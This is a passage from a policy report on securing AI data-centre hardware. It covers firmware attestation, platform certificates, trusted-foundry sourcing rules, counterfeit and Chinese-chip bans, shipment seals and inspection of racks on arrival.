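| Power shelves, cooling and optical transceivers | Outside these guides | Nothing |

NVIDIA has documented the switch tray most clearly. The tray has separate security chips, called external roots of trust, that each protect another component's flash memory. The flash holds two copies of the component's firmware, and the security chip measures both, along with its own firmware, so an attacker cannot hide altered code in the spare copy.

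The BMC collects these reports and makes them available to the verifier over a dedicated management connection. Since each security chip signs its own report, a compromised BMC could withhold a report but not change one unnoticed. The assessor should compare the reports with a full list of expected devices and count any missing report as a failure.

Each tray has five of these reporting chips, including one for each of its two NVLink switch chips. A rack with nine switch trays would produce 45 SPDM reports, plus nine reports from TPMs. The TPM reports go through the host processor's network connection and are fairly narrow. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* describes only two of the TPM's registers, which cover the core start-up firmware, its drivers and its security settings.

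The GPUs and network cards on the compute tray have their own attestation functions. NVIDIA lists SPDM support for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 cards, and the newer NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* identifies two targets on a BlueField card, one for its processors and network functions and one for its BMC. An assessor who queried only the first would miss a compromised BMC on the card.

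A regulator would need to check GPU support before relying on it. NVIDIA's list of GPU verification results includes an architecture check whose description names only Ampere and Hopper, but the GB200 uses Blackwell. The documentation may be out of date. An assessor could find out by running the exact verifier on the exact GPU model before the operator orders thousands.

The compute tray's BMC and host processors probably use security chips like those in the switch tray, but a licence should require confirmation. The operator could ask the supplier for a table listing every device that has firmware, how it attests, and which of its measurements have reference values. In its documentation, OpenPRoT, an open-source project for firmware on security chips, similarly requires hardware vendors to describe how their devices protect keys and take the first measurement, because the strength of attestation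 depends on the underlying hardware.

NVIDIA's guides to switch-tray and network-card attestation do not cover the power-shelf controllers. The operator would have to handle the controllers' firmware another way, such as by reinstalling it from a trusted copy.

### Open designs for the root of trust

Every attestation report depends on the root of trust, and outsiders often cannot see how it works. Gu and colleagues studied the H100's driver code, patents and presentations but could not determine which of two security processors inside the GPU produces the report. They found a similar shortage of public information throughout the system. A regulator would have to accept the maker's description of the root of trust.

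Caliptra is an attempt to fix this with a root of trust that anyone can examine. It is a block of circuitry that a chip designer can add to a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a free design for data-centre processors, GPUs and drives, with a public specification and open firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and make up the committee that decides major technical questions. A common design also lets researchers study one root of trust thoroughly instead of a different one for each product.

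Caliptra is well past the planning stage. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025. According to the CHIPS Alliance conference programme, by October 2026 engineers from Google and lowRISC, a non-profit hardware developer, were due to present their work on testing version 2.2. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to using it. In 2024, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* reported that Google was also working with suppliers to put Caliptra in their GPUs, network processors, BMCs and drives.

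Microsoft describes adoption of Caliptra since version 1.0 as broad. That is encouraging, but it is not a count of chips in service, and a company can belong to the project without using the design in all its products. If a licence gave credit for Caliptra, the operator would need written confirmation that each hardware model contains it.

OpenTitan is an older open design that Google and its partners began in 2019. *OpenTitan Becomes the First Open-Source Silicon Root of Trust to Ship* (Machine Herald, March 2026), an AI-written article based on a Google announcement, reported that Chromebooks containing OpenTitan were on sale and that Google planned to use it in data centres later that year. OpenTitan has therefore reached commercial production, but there is less evidence that it protects AI servers.

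An open design lets outsiders look for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses before production. It doesn't show that the foundry followed the design, so the buyer must still trust the foundry or find a way to examine the finished chip.

### Checking the parts list

SPDM can show that a network card is genuine, but not that it is the card the factory installed. To make that check possible, the manufacturer lists the server's components in a signed platform certificate at the factory, and the list can be compared with what arrives.

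NIST tested the idea with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), HP, Intel and Seagate. Diamond and colleagues describe the process for a Dell server. After assembly, software records the components, and the server's BMC creates a private key that its hardware protects. Dell then signs a certificate that lists the components and is tied to that key.

When the server arrives, the buyer runs a verification tool that needs no internet connection. The tool checks Dell's signature and challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the private key. If either step fails, the tool stops and reports the failure. Otherwise, it inventories the server's components and compares that inventory with the certificate. If someone has removed or swapped a listed component, the tool reports a mismatch and logs the expected and detected components.

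The NIST team built working versions of this process for laptops and servers. HPE stored the certificate on its servers at the factory and tied it to a TPM. For Intel's system, the buyer downloaded the parts data from a website. They also connected three Seagate drives to the Intel server and had each drive sign a challenge and report its firmware hashes. The team sent the results to an inventory system and flagged later changes on a security dashboard.

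The team then simulated several problems. It imitated a swapped component by giving Intel's tool the parts list for a different machine, and the check failed as it should. The check also failed when the team supplied the wrong platform certificate. In another test, the team changed a virtual machine's simulated hardware, and the monitoring system detected the change.

HP's laptops also reacted to signs of tampering. A laptop restarted to block a simulated attempt to get into its firmware settings. After software repeatedly tried to change a setting without authorisation, the laptop shut off the interface for such changes until the next restart. When the team removed the cover, the laptop locked until an administrator unlocked it.

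The component tests show that the tools can detect when a machine's components differ from a list. They provide little evidence that the tools would catch a skilled attacker, because nobody tried to build a part that would evade detection. Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. Some of the software was a prototype, and the project did not include a GPU server. A regulator should ask for the same demonstration on an AI rack, with physical swaps, before relying on the tools.

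The comparison is also weak because, for many components, the tool reads the maker, model and serial number that the component itself reports. A counterfeit could match the list by reporting a copied serial number. Giving each component a private key, as in the Seagate drives, could solve this, because a counterfeiter would have to steal the key. A licence could require the platform certificate to list the public keys of all attesting components, so that a copied serial number would not be enough.

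Platform certificates also need maintenance. If a technician replaces a failed memory module, the server no longer matches its certificate. The standards allow for a delta certificate, which records an authorised change and refers back to the original. The owner usually issues the delta certificate. Under a licence, this would let a careless or dishonest operator approve a substituted part, so an independent assessor should review any changes made before commissioning. Dell took a stricter approach in the NIST project, where its technicians created the new component list and Dell signed it.

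### What a pass establishes

A device that passes attestation holds a private key that its maker certified and has not revoked. Its measured firmware and settings matched the maker's approved values when it produced the report. With a platform certificate, the operator also knows that the listed components match the factory's record. The table applies this to the five kinds of compromise described earlier.

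| Compromise | Would these checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Yes, if the device measures that firmware and has a reference value for it |
| Counterfeit or substituted part | Yes, if the genuine part has a certified key; less reliably if it has only a serial number |
| Implant on a board | Only if it changes something that the device measures |
| Hardware Trojan in a chip | No |
| Flaw in genuine firmware | Only if the maker has withdrawn that version |

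A pass is therefore strong evidence that a known device is running genuine firmware, but weak evidence that its circuits are unaltered. Genuine firmware can also contain serious flaws, so a pass does not mean it is safe. Someone who has physically handled a machine may be able to forge its reports.

The identity check and the firmware check both depend on the device's maker. NVIDIA, for example, certifies the identity of its network devices and also supplies the reference values for their firmware. If an attacker inside the company got malicious firmware approved, devices running it would pass. An independent verifier would protect the operator from mistakes or dishonesty in the checking, but it would still accept the maker's signed values.

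### False alarms

A device can fail a check without having been tampered with. NVIDIA has published an advisory about Hopper GPUs that failed attestation after legitimate repairs. If diagnostics find a fault in part of a GPU's memory, NVIDIA can permanently switch off the affected channels by programming fuses in the hardware. The GPU then works normally and the owner doesn't have to return it, but the repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values as valid.

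The advisory lists five affected driver versions and recommends upgrading to version 550.127.05 or later. It also suggests that operators cite it when explaining a failure to their security teams. Citing the advisory would be too weak as a licence condition, because the advisory shows that a harmless cause exists but not that it applies to a particular GPU. Upgrading the driver and repeating the check is a better test, because a GPU that failed only because of a repair should then pass.

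Other routine work can cause mismatches. NVIDIA supplies reference values for a switch tray's BMC and FPGA as a pair, so updating only one can leave the tray without a valid reference. A tray may also fail briefly if the assessor checks it during an update.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a large cluster. NVIDIA's advisory does not give a rate, so suppose that 0.5% of GPUs have a harmless mismatch. In a cluster of 576, the operator should expect about three, and the chance of at least one is

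1 − 0.995⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 94%

Suppose also that an attacker has altered one GPU in 100,000 and that the check always detects it. About 500 harmless GPUs would then fail for every altered one. Staff who see hundreds of harmless failures may start to approve failed GPUs without investigating, which would help an attacker.

A licence should therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate rather than a violation. The operator would isolate the device from anything that holds model weights and save the full report, including which measurements did not match. It would then install the maker's recommended update and repeat the check with a new nonce. If the device passed, it could go into service, and the record would show why it had failed the first check.

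If the device failed again, the maker would have to provide a signed explanation giving the device's serial number and the measurements that changed. Without one, the operator would replace the device and send it for physical inspection. Putting the device into service anyway, or changing the reference values to make it pass, would be a violation.

The regulator should also check whether many devices in a delivery have the same unexplained mismatch. The cause could be an error in the manifest or altered firmware loaded at the factory. The operator should hold the whole delivery until the maker can show which it is.

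## The case for buying only from controlled sources

Attestation cannot reveal a hardware Trojan, and the buyer of a finished accelerator cannot easily examine its billions of transistors. Supporters of source control therefore want operators to buy only from companies whose staff, factories and suppliers an outside body has vetted. During production, a limited number of people can reach the design files and wafers, and their employer can watch them. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed US purchasing rule, states that risks in a chip become exponentially harder to find and reduce once the chip is built into a product.

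Source control also supports attestation, because attestation results are only as reliable as the maker's security. Operators can easily share the vetting, since one review of a chip design or factory covers every unit produced, whichever operator buys it.

The main precedent is the US Defense Department (DoD), which has bought some of its chips this way since 2004.

### Why the Trusted Foundry programme began

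By the early 2000s, chip manufacturing was moving to Asia, and each new generation of factory cost more than the last. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, explained the Department of Defense's problem to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Weapons need small numbers of unusual chips, sometimes for decades, while chipmakers earn their money from consumer products that change quickly, so the department had little influence over the industry. Officials also feared that foreign suppliers would give adversaries more chances to insert malicious code or steal designs.

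In 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme the next year. They relied on IBM alone because no other US firm could make the advanced chips they needed.

In 2006 the department began to add suppliers of older technologies. By August 2014 it had 64 trusted suppliers, but Mak reported that customers made little use of suppliers other than IBM because only IBM offered leading-edge chips. Even so, about 30% of major weapons programmes relied on the Trusted Foundry, according to DoD budget documents for fiscal 2018.

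### What an accredited supplier must do

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a defence agency, runs the programme. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes behind a chip. The agency accredits companies for design, mask-making, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing, as well as brokers and firms that combine several customers' orders. Suppliers need security clearances for their facilities and staff. They must keep a documented chain of custody, prevent tampering, and protect chips from anyone trying to work out their function or weaknesses.

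*NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes accreditation as a set of extra steps on a commercial production line, so it does not require a separate factory. Coleman, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. For classified chips, the panel's examples of these steps include designing on a classified network, having cleared staff oversee the handling of masks and wafers, and packaging in a secure room.

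The strictest level, Category 1A, is awarded for protection and does not require modern technology. Sandia National Laboratories earned it for a production line that makes radiation-resistant chips with 0.35-micrometre features, a size the commercial industry reached in the 1990s.

The department requires an accredited supplier only for chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use. Most of the chips in its systems are ordinary commercial products, and the panel found that the vast majority of the department's purchases bypass the trusted supply chain. Standard GPUs are also commercial products, so the Trusted Foundry rule would not apply to most AI hardware even if a defence agency were buying it.

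DMEA and Coleman's panel also disagree about what accreditation achieves. DMEA lists preventing tampering among its aims. The panel concluded that the programme mainly stops secrets from leaking, and that it assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice prevents malicious changes. That is a serious limit for an AI operator, whose main worry is an altered chip.

### The sale of IBM's chip plants

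In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company with US headquarters and foreign owners. The business was so costly to run that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. The companies completed the deal in July 2015.

Mak found that the department had no near-term alternative to IBM's services and that its strategy had never addressed the risk of relying on one source, although an advisory board had called for urgent action ten years earlier. The Potomac Institute likewise found that the department had no plan for losing access.

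The programme survived because GlobalFoundries sought accreditation itself. In 2023 it won a new ten-year supply contract, which GlobalFoundries (2023) said would cover chips from US plants with Category 1A status. Another former IBM plant, in East Fishkill, New York, now belongs to onsemi. *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (Business Wire, 2024) reported the plant's accreditation.

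However, the accredited lines have fallen behind the leading edge. GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Its 12-nanometre process received accreditation in March 2023, and Coleman found no plan at that time to accredit anything more advanced. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs use a much newer TSMC process. The government has since funded Intel to make leading-edge chips for defence customers through its Secure Enclave programme, but that does not give commercial operators an accredited source of GPUs.

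### From vetted people to production data

The department could not afford its own leading-edge factories, and the National Academies found in 2024 that top chip companies sometimes avoid its business. It therefore needed a way to use ordinary commercial production lines. It adopted "quantifiable assurance", which uses data from a chip's design and manufacture to look for signs of tampering.

A military GPS receiver helped start this approach. The chip needed a technology that no accredited supplier offered, and the department refused to waive its rule. The programme's engineers then drew up their own protections for a commercial foundry. The department approved them as a pilot, but getting access took more than two years.

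Modern factories already record enormous amounts of data to find defects. Quantifiable assurance reuses these records for an independent security check:

- **Timing:** A batch of wafers normally moves between steps on a predictable schedule. An unexplained delay could mean that someone removed the batch to alter it.
- **Process measurements:** Reviewers compare the customer's batch with others to see whether the factory treated it differently.
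- **Production counts:** The numbers of wafers started, scrapped and shipped should agree. A surplus could mean that someone made unauthorised copies.
- **Design records:** Reviewers check outside circuit blocks and use layout methods that make it harder to add a Trojan or easier to notice one.

The department tested these ideas in a programme called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes. BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips, two for an Intel process and one for GlobalFoundries. Design began in November 2021, and the factories finished the wafers in May 2023. The pilot confirmed that companies already recorded almost all the data the department wanted. It also found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities.

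The pilot was less successful as a routine check. Staff compiled the data by hand in different formats, reviewers struggled with the volume, and companies were reluctant to share trade secrets. The pilot did not cover packaging and tested only the lowest of three assurance levels. It was meant to test whether the data requirements were workable, so it did not measure how often altered chips would be detected.

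Coleman's panel supported the approach but called its name a misnomer, because nobody can measure assurance as a number. Reviewers can only judge whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use. The panel recommended combining the two systems, using production data to check for tampering and adding accreditation where a chip involves secrets.

### Defence policy in 2026

The transition has been slow. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a January 2021 deadline for new supply-chain standards. The NSA had declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time. The department said it could not plan a full transition until someone proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one. A congressional committee worried that this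 condition was impossible to meet because no one can prove that any security model works.

DoD's current policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), keeps both approaches. It tells defence agencies to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when available. For their wider needs, agencies may use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method that the agency head has approved. Evidence-based assurance takes account of a chip's security features, test results, third-party circuit blocks and precautions against counterfeits.

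NSA published two more detailed reports on August 25, 2026, according to its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. One catalogues threats to custom chips, and the other recommends protections for the lowest assurance level. Jamison (2026) reported in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that the catalogue has 18 categories of compromise and that the report on protections is the first of three. Rambus, which sells chip security technology, explained that programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. They should then apply further checks to any stage outside the accredited process.

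The NSA's guidance mainly covers single-die packages. Multi-chip modules, 3D packages and the firmware that runs on a chip are outside its main scope. A data-centre GPU combines several dies and stacks of memory in one package, so a regulator could use the NSA's advice for each die but would need its own rules for the package.

### Rules on counterfeits and Chinese chips

Other defence rules control purchases without certifying a factory. Under section 818 of the fiscal 2012 defence act and the contract clauses that implement it, large contractors must run systems to detect and avoid counterfeit electronic parts. A contractor must first try to buy a part from the original manufacturer, an authorised distributor, or a seller that gets its stock only from them. If the part is out of production, the contractor may use another supplier it has approved, but is then responsible for the part's authenticity.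 It must also be able to trace parts back to the manufacturer and generally cannot bill the government for replacing counterfeits.

An AI operator could follow these rules fairly easily for new accelerators, which it can buy from the maker or an authorised integrator. Following them for replacement parts in an ageing cluster would be harder, because the authorised supply may have run out. Even if the operator follows the rules, it can only establish that a part is genuine, so it would not detect a chip whose design someone altered before production.

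From December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 defence act bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The government can add other companies with ties to foreign countries of concern. The FAR Council published its proposed rule on February 17, 2026, and accepted comments until April 20. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The act sets the start date, so a late rule would give contractors less time to prepare.

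Under the proposal, a company that wants to sell to the government would first make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products. It could search government lists and manufacturers' websites or use commercial tracing tools. If it still could not tell whether its products contained banned chips, it would have to ask its suppliers. It would then certify that its products contained none, or disclose any it knew about so the agency could consider an exception.

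The duty would also apply to subcontractors. A contractor that found or suspected a banned chip after winning the contract would have to report it within 72 hours, although the act allows up to 60 days for some reports. The act protects a company from civil liability if it promptly reports a banned chip in another company's product.

There are several exceptions. Agencies may keep and repair equipment they already own. Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until December 23, 2028, and an agency head could grant renewable waivers of up to two years.

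The rule would cover commercial IT services, so it would probably affect a cloud company that sells computing to a federal agency. It would not restrict a cluster that serves only private customers. It would have little effect on accelerators, because NVIDIA and its main US rivals do not use these three companies to make their leading chips. It matters more for storage drives, memory modules and the cheap controllers on boards and power supplies, because the three companies make these products or could supply chips for them.

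### Bills of materials

To apply such a ban, an operator needs to know who made the chips inside each machine. A hardware bill of materials can list each component's manufacturer and origin. CISA published a framework for these lists in 2023, with standard ways to describe components so that buyers could compare lists from different suppliers.

Techzine's *Blind trust in hardware vendors is always a bad idea*, based on a 2026 interview with Brian Dunphy of the security company Eclypsium, reported that data-centre customers increasingly ask for these lists because they want to know where each chip comes from. Dunphy argued that owners should check the lists against the hardware that is physically present. Eclypsium sells tools for that job, so he has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound because a supplier can make a mistake in the list or falsify it to satisfy the buyer.

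Origin can also be hard to establish. In the department's pilot with BAE and Raytheon, country of origin was the only requested item that companies could not be confirmed to record during design and manufacture. A server contains far more components than those three chips, and many come from distributors who buy from several factories. A licence could initially cover only the parts that contain firmware or carry data, leaving out parts such as resistors and screws.

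### Where accelerators come from

TSMC makes the main dies for most leading accelerators, including those of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, and does most of this work in Taiwan. Even the Blackwell dies from its Arizona plant have gone to Taiwan for packaging. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory for these accelerators.

The United States is trying to do more of this work domestically. Congress appropriated $39 billion to help build and expand chip plants, according to the GAO. Support for packaging has been less consistent, and the GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under its national packaging programme. Amkor broke ground on a large packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025, and SK hynix has announced a memory packaging plant in Indiana. Until plants like these are in full production, a rule allowing only American-made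 accelerators would leave operators with almost nothing to buy.

A practical rule would therefore have to accept factories in allied countries and set conditions for each stage of production. Coleman's panel rated the risk of tampering at each stage of making a custom defence chip. The table applies those ratings to a Blackwell GPU and lists what a regulator could ask for.

| Stage | Panel's risk rating | Who does the work for Blackwell | What a regulator could require |
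|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | NVIDIA, with some outside circuit blocks | Access logs and a review of outside blocks |
| Design verification | Medium-high | NVIDIA | An independent check of the final design files |
| Masks and wafers | Medium-low | TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona | Production data and wafer counts |
| Packaging | High | Plants in Taiwan, with memory from three countries | A record of every die and memory stack |
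| Testing | High | Test and assembly contractors | Custody records and counts of failed units |
| Firmware and configuration | High | NVIDIA, board makers and integrators | Signed firmware and attestation on arrival |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and they may not carry over exactly to a GPU. Still, they suggest that the Trusted Foundry programme has traditionally focused on the wrong stage. The panel considered it extremely difficult to alter a chip unnoticed in a modern, highly automated factory. As described earlier, researchers have made a working chip from a maliciously altered layout, so an attack at this stage is possible, but the panel thought an adversary would find easier opportunities elsewhere. It advised against making mask and wafer production the priority for new spending.

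A simple calculation shows why one secure factory is not enough. Suppose each of the 25 factory sites that supply a Vera Rubin rack independently had a 1% chance of sending out a tampered part. The chance of at least one tampered part would be

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

If the government made one of the 25 sites perfectly secure, the chance would fall only to about 21%. The sites don't deserve equal attention, because a tampered GPU could do more harm than a tampered power supply. But a rule that covered only the foundry would leave most of the opportunities to tamper.

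### Who should provide the evidence

The chip designer is the best company to collect evidence about an accelerator. An operator that buys a few thousand GPUs has no contract with the foundry and little chance of seeing its records, but NVIDIA is one of TSMC's most important customers and has far more influence over it than the Defense Department ever had over the chip industry. Google and Amazon are in an even better position when they operate chips they commissioned.

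A regulator could review each accelerator design once and let licensed operators buy only accelerators with a reviewed design. The designer would submit production data for each batch, and an independent laboratory would examine the data under a confidentiality agreement. The operator would only have to buy from the designer or an authorised seller, obtain a bill of materials, and check on arrival that the serial numbers match the reviewed batches.

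The defence pilots show how this could fail. The quantifiable assurance approach the department was developing in 2023 did not cover off-the-shelf chips, so nobody had tested it on a product like a commercial GPU. Even companies that had agreed to take part had trouble sharing data. A foreign foundry might refuse to give a US regulator records that reveal how well its process works. The regulator would then need an agreement with the foundry's government, or would have to accept a summary from the designer.

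Export controls are a precedent for official lists in this industry. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips fall into a restricted category if the designer is not on the US government's list of approved or authorised companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule of November 2026 left them fewer ways to overcome this presumption. The aim is to keep chips from reaching China, so being on the list is not evidence that a company protects its chips against tampering. But the government already has to know who designs, makes and packages advanced chips, and it could add security conditions to the same system.

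Approved lists also reduce resilience. If only one or two companies qualify, the operator can end up as dependent on them as the Defense Department was on IBM, and an attacker knows which companies to infiltrate. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using diverse suppliers where feasible, alongside lists of qualified manufacturers. Operators can do this for drives, transceivers and network switches, but usually not for GPUs, because software written for one maker's accelerators may need a lot of work to run on another's.

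### Why a trusted origin does not prove integrity

Critics of source control point out that a buyer can know who owns a factory and where it is without knowing what a particular employee did there. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an engineer in Texas as well as one in Taiwan. Coleman's panel made the same point about the Trusted Foundry, saying it is reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not sabotaged a chip but impossible to prove it. A ban on Chinese suppliers would remove some obvious opportunities for tampering but would not stop a Chinese agent at an approved company.

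An accredited foundry copies whatever design it receives, so if an attacker hid a Trojan in a purchased circuit block, the foundry would reproduce it and the production data for every batch would look normal. In the GPS project, the department required its contractors to hand over all design information, but licensing and confidentiality terms kept important circuit blocks out of the files, so government laboratories had only a limited ability to rebuild and check the designs. A GPU regulator could face the same obstacle on a larger scale.

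Supporters can fairly reply that they never claimed source control proves hardware is free of tampering. Source control forces an attacker to get inside a vetted company, act without alerting colleagues, and leave consistent records. It also helps after an operator finds an altered GPU, because good records can show which other chips came from the same batch and which clusters received them, information that a passing attestation report could not provide.

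The case for controlled sources justifies basic conditions, such as authorised sellers, traceable batches and a review of third-party circuit blocks, but buyers still need to check the hardware on delivery. The factory's records end when the finished rack leaves the loading dock, so they won't show whether anyone altered it after that.

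## The case for guarding shipments and inspecting what arrives

An implant on a server board may not appear in an attestation report, and a substituted part in a power supply may not produce any report. But both are physical objects, and someone needed time alone with the machine to install them. Supporters of physical checks therefore want operators to guard hardware in transit and look inside it on arrival. These checks also do not depend on the maker's keys. An attacker with a stolen signing key could get altered firmware through attestation but could not use the key to hide an extra chip from a camera.

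According to Overhaul's *Building the future of AI with AI hardware security*, shipments of AI servers are often most vulnerable while they wait, change hands or sit near their destination. Overhaul sells cargo security and is writing about losses, but someone who can steal a server from a yard can also open it there.

### Seals, markings and custody records

A lock delays an intruder, while a seal leaves evidence that someone got in. Roger Johnston, who led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested seals for government agencies and companies, insisted on this distinction. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005), he added that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on how people buy, store, fit, inspect and record it.

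For an AI rack, factory staff would fit numbered seals to each server, then to the rack and its crate. They would photograph the seals and send the photos and numbers to the operator separately from the shipment, so that nobody on the route could alter both the seals and the records. Dell sells a simpler version for business PCs, with seals on the machine, tape on the box and more seals on the pallet. The innermost seal matters most, because an attacker has to open the server to reach the board.

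A forger can print a number, so a unique surface marking is better. For example, factory staff could brush clear lacquer containing glitter across a screw and the edge of the lid. The flakes settle at random, and turning the screw breaks the pattern. The factory staff take a close-up photograph, and the receiving team takes a second one and uses software to overlay the two. A forger would have to replace hundreds of flakes at the same positions and angles.

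*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more ambitious seal, an enclosure with a conductive mesh in its walls. The device inside would derive a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh would destroy the key, so an opened machine could no longer sign an attestation report. The proposal is meant for AI developers who want to prove how they use their chips, but it would also suit shipping. The enclosure is difficult to build because it has to let out an accelerator's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts. The paper lists it as future work.

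Escorts limit an attacker's time with the cargo. Two people would stay with the truck from one loading dock to the other, so that neither is alone with it, and a direct route would avoid most warehouse stops. A tracker can alert the operator to an unplanned stop, but it is a poor substitute for an escort. Johnston (2006), in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, warned that civilian GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker can send the tracker a false signal, and encrypting the tracker's messages to headquarters doesn't help, because the position it encrypts is already wrong.

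Johnston was equally critical of radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the radio labels that warehouses use to count stock. His team started with no knowledge of the tags and within two weeks demonstrated five ways to defeat them, using less than $20 of parts. Those tags dated from 2006, so an operator should ask for recent test results on any model it is considering.

The custody record connects these measures. At each handover, the person giving up the cargo and the person taking it sign for the time, place, seal numbers and condition of the crates, and the operator gets a copy immediately. Gaps in the record are the most useful part because they help the operator decide which load to examine first, such as one whose truck took eleven hours to make a four-hour trip.

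### How easily people defeat seals

Johnston's team studied 244 seal designs, from cheap plastic to expensive electronics. To defeat a seal, the team had to open it and then reseal the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. The results were poor for the seals:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
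| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More than half of these designs had critical uses, and about 19% were used in nuclear safeguards. On average, each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about a quarter of a second to the time an attack took. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, had already reported 289 successful attacks, at least one on every seal they tested, all using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, noted that manufacturers, sellers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

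The figures are old, come from specialists who practised, and cover only defeating the seal. An attacker who intercepts a shipment must also reach the cargo, open a server, fit the implant and put everything back. But the seals add little to that work. At the median of 43 seconds per crate, defeating the seals on ten crates would take about seven minutes. A seal also protects only the opening it closes, and Johnston warned that an intruder can enter a shipping container through its wall and repair the hole fairly quickly.

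Johnston argued that simple, inexpensive countermeasures almost always exist and can make a seal much better at revealing tampering. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks and to have handled defeated seals. The 2002 paper found that users almost never made such changes. A licence could require the operator to train its receiving staff on defeated seals and to lock up its unused seals and seal records. Johnston's list of at least 105 types of attack includes getting duplicates from the seal factory and altering the recorded serial numbers.

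An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase that evidence. Johnston's team built more than 20 "anti-evidence" seals that avoid this problem by storing secret information and erasing it when someone opens the container. The intruder has nothing to hide and doesn't know what to counterfeit. One prototype, with parts costing less than $8, sits inside the container and displays a code that changes over time. Opening the container shows the current code and erases all the later ones. The seal also helps verify that the inspector opened the container, because only someone who did could report the right code.

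An intact ordinary seal is weak evidence that nobody has opened a server, though a broken one is a good reason to take the server apart. If the seals, as staff actually use them, reveal half of all break-ins, and the operator put the chance that someone had opened a shipment at 1 in 1,000, finding the seals intact would lower that chance only to about 1 in 2,000. Los Alamos National Laboratory has pointed out that a defeated seal doesn't automatically mean the whole security programme has failed, and in this case the rest of the programme is the inspection on arrival.

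### What happens at the loading dock

The inspection should start with quick checks that don't require opening the machine. Before anyone unwraps the crate, two people examine its seals and markings on camera and compare them with the factory's photographs. They then weigh the crate. This could reveal a missing tray or an added box of electronics, but a rack weighs more than a tonne, so an implant of a few grams would be too light to notice.

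Staff next compare the serial number on each part's label with the factory's list and with the number the part reports electronically. If the label and the electronic number don't match, someone may have swapped the part or moved the label. A match is less conclusive, so the operator should also check the platform certificate and device keys at this point.

The inspector then opens the server, photographs both sides of each board, and compares the pictures with a known-good board that the maker and an independent laboratory have examined closely. Software can line up the images and mark every difference. Many differences will be innocent, because factories switch between equivalent parts from different suppliers and revise their boards during production. The inspector therefore needs the maker's list of approved parts for each revision. NIST's summary of a 2026 workshop lists a similar lesson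 for cloud providers, which must verify that their hardware is authentic but cannot do it alone.

Inspectors can also compare the boards in a large delivery with one another. If 9,999 boards of the same revision match and one has an extra component, that board stands out even without a factory reference. This doesn't work if someone altered the whole batch, so the operator still needs a board from outside the delivery.

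Photographs miss anything under a metal shield, beneath a chip or between the layers of a board. X-rays pass through the board's plastic and reveal the denser metal of the solder, wires and chips. A flat X-ray shows all the layers on top of each other, so a small addition can be hidden among them. A CT scan, which combines X-rays from many angles, can separate the layers but takes longer. The thick metal cold plates on liquid-cooled accelerators also obstruct X-rays, so it is easier to X-ray boards at the factory before the cold plates go on. X-rays of the board can find an extra chip, but a change to the circuit inside a chip is much harder to find.

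Inspectors use electrical tests to find parts that are visible but don't look wrong. An extra chip connected to a data line slightly changes the line's resistance and the shape of the signals on it. With the power off, the inspector measures the lines between the BMC and its flash memory and compares the results with the known-good board. With the power on, the inspector can also compare how much current each section draws. Neither test can reliably detect a difference smaller than the normal variation between boards, so the current test could miss an implant that draws almost nothing until its owner activates it.

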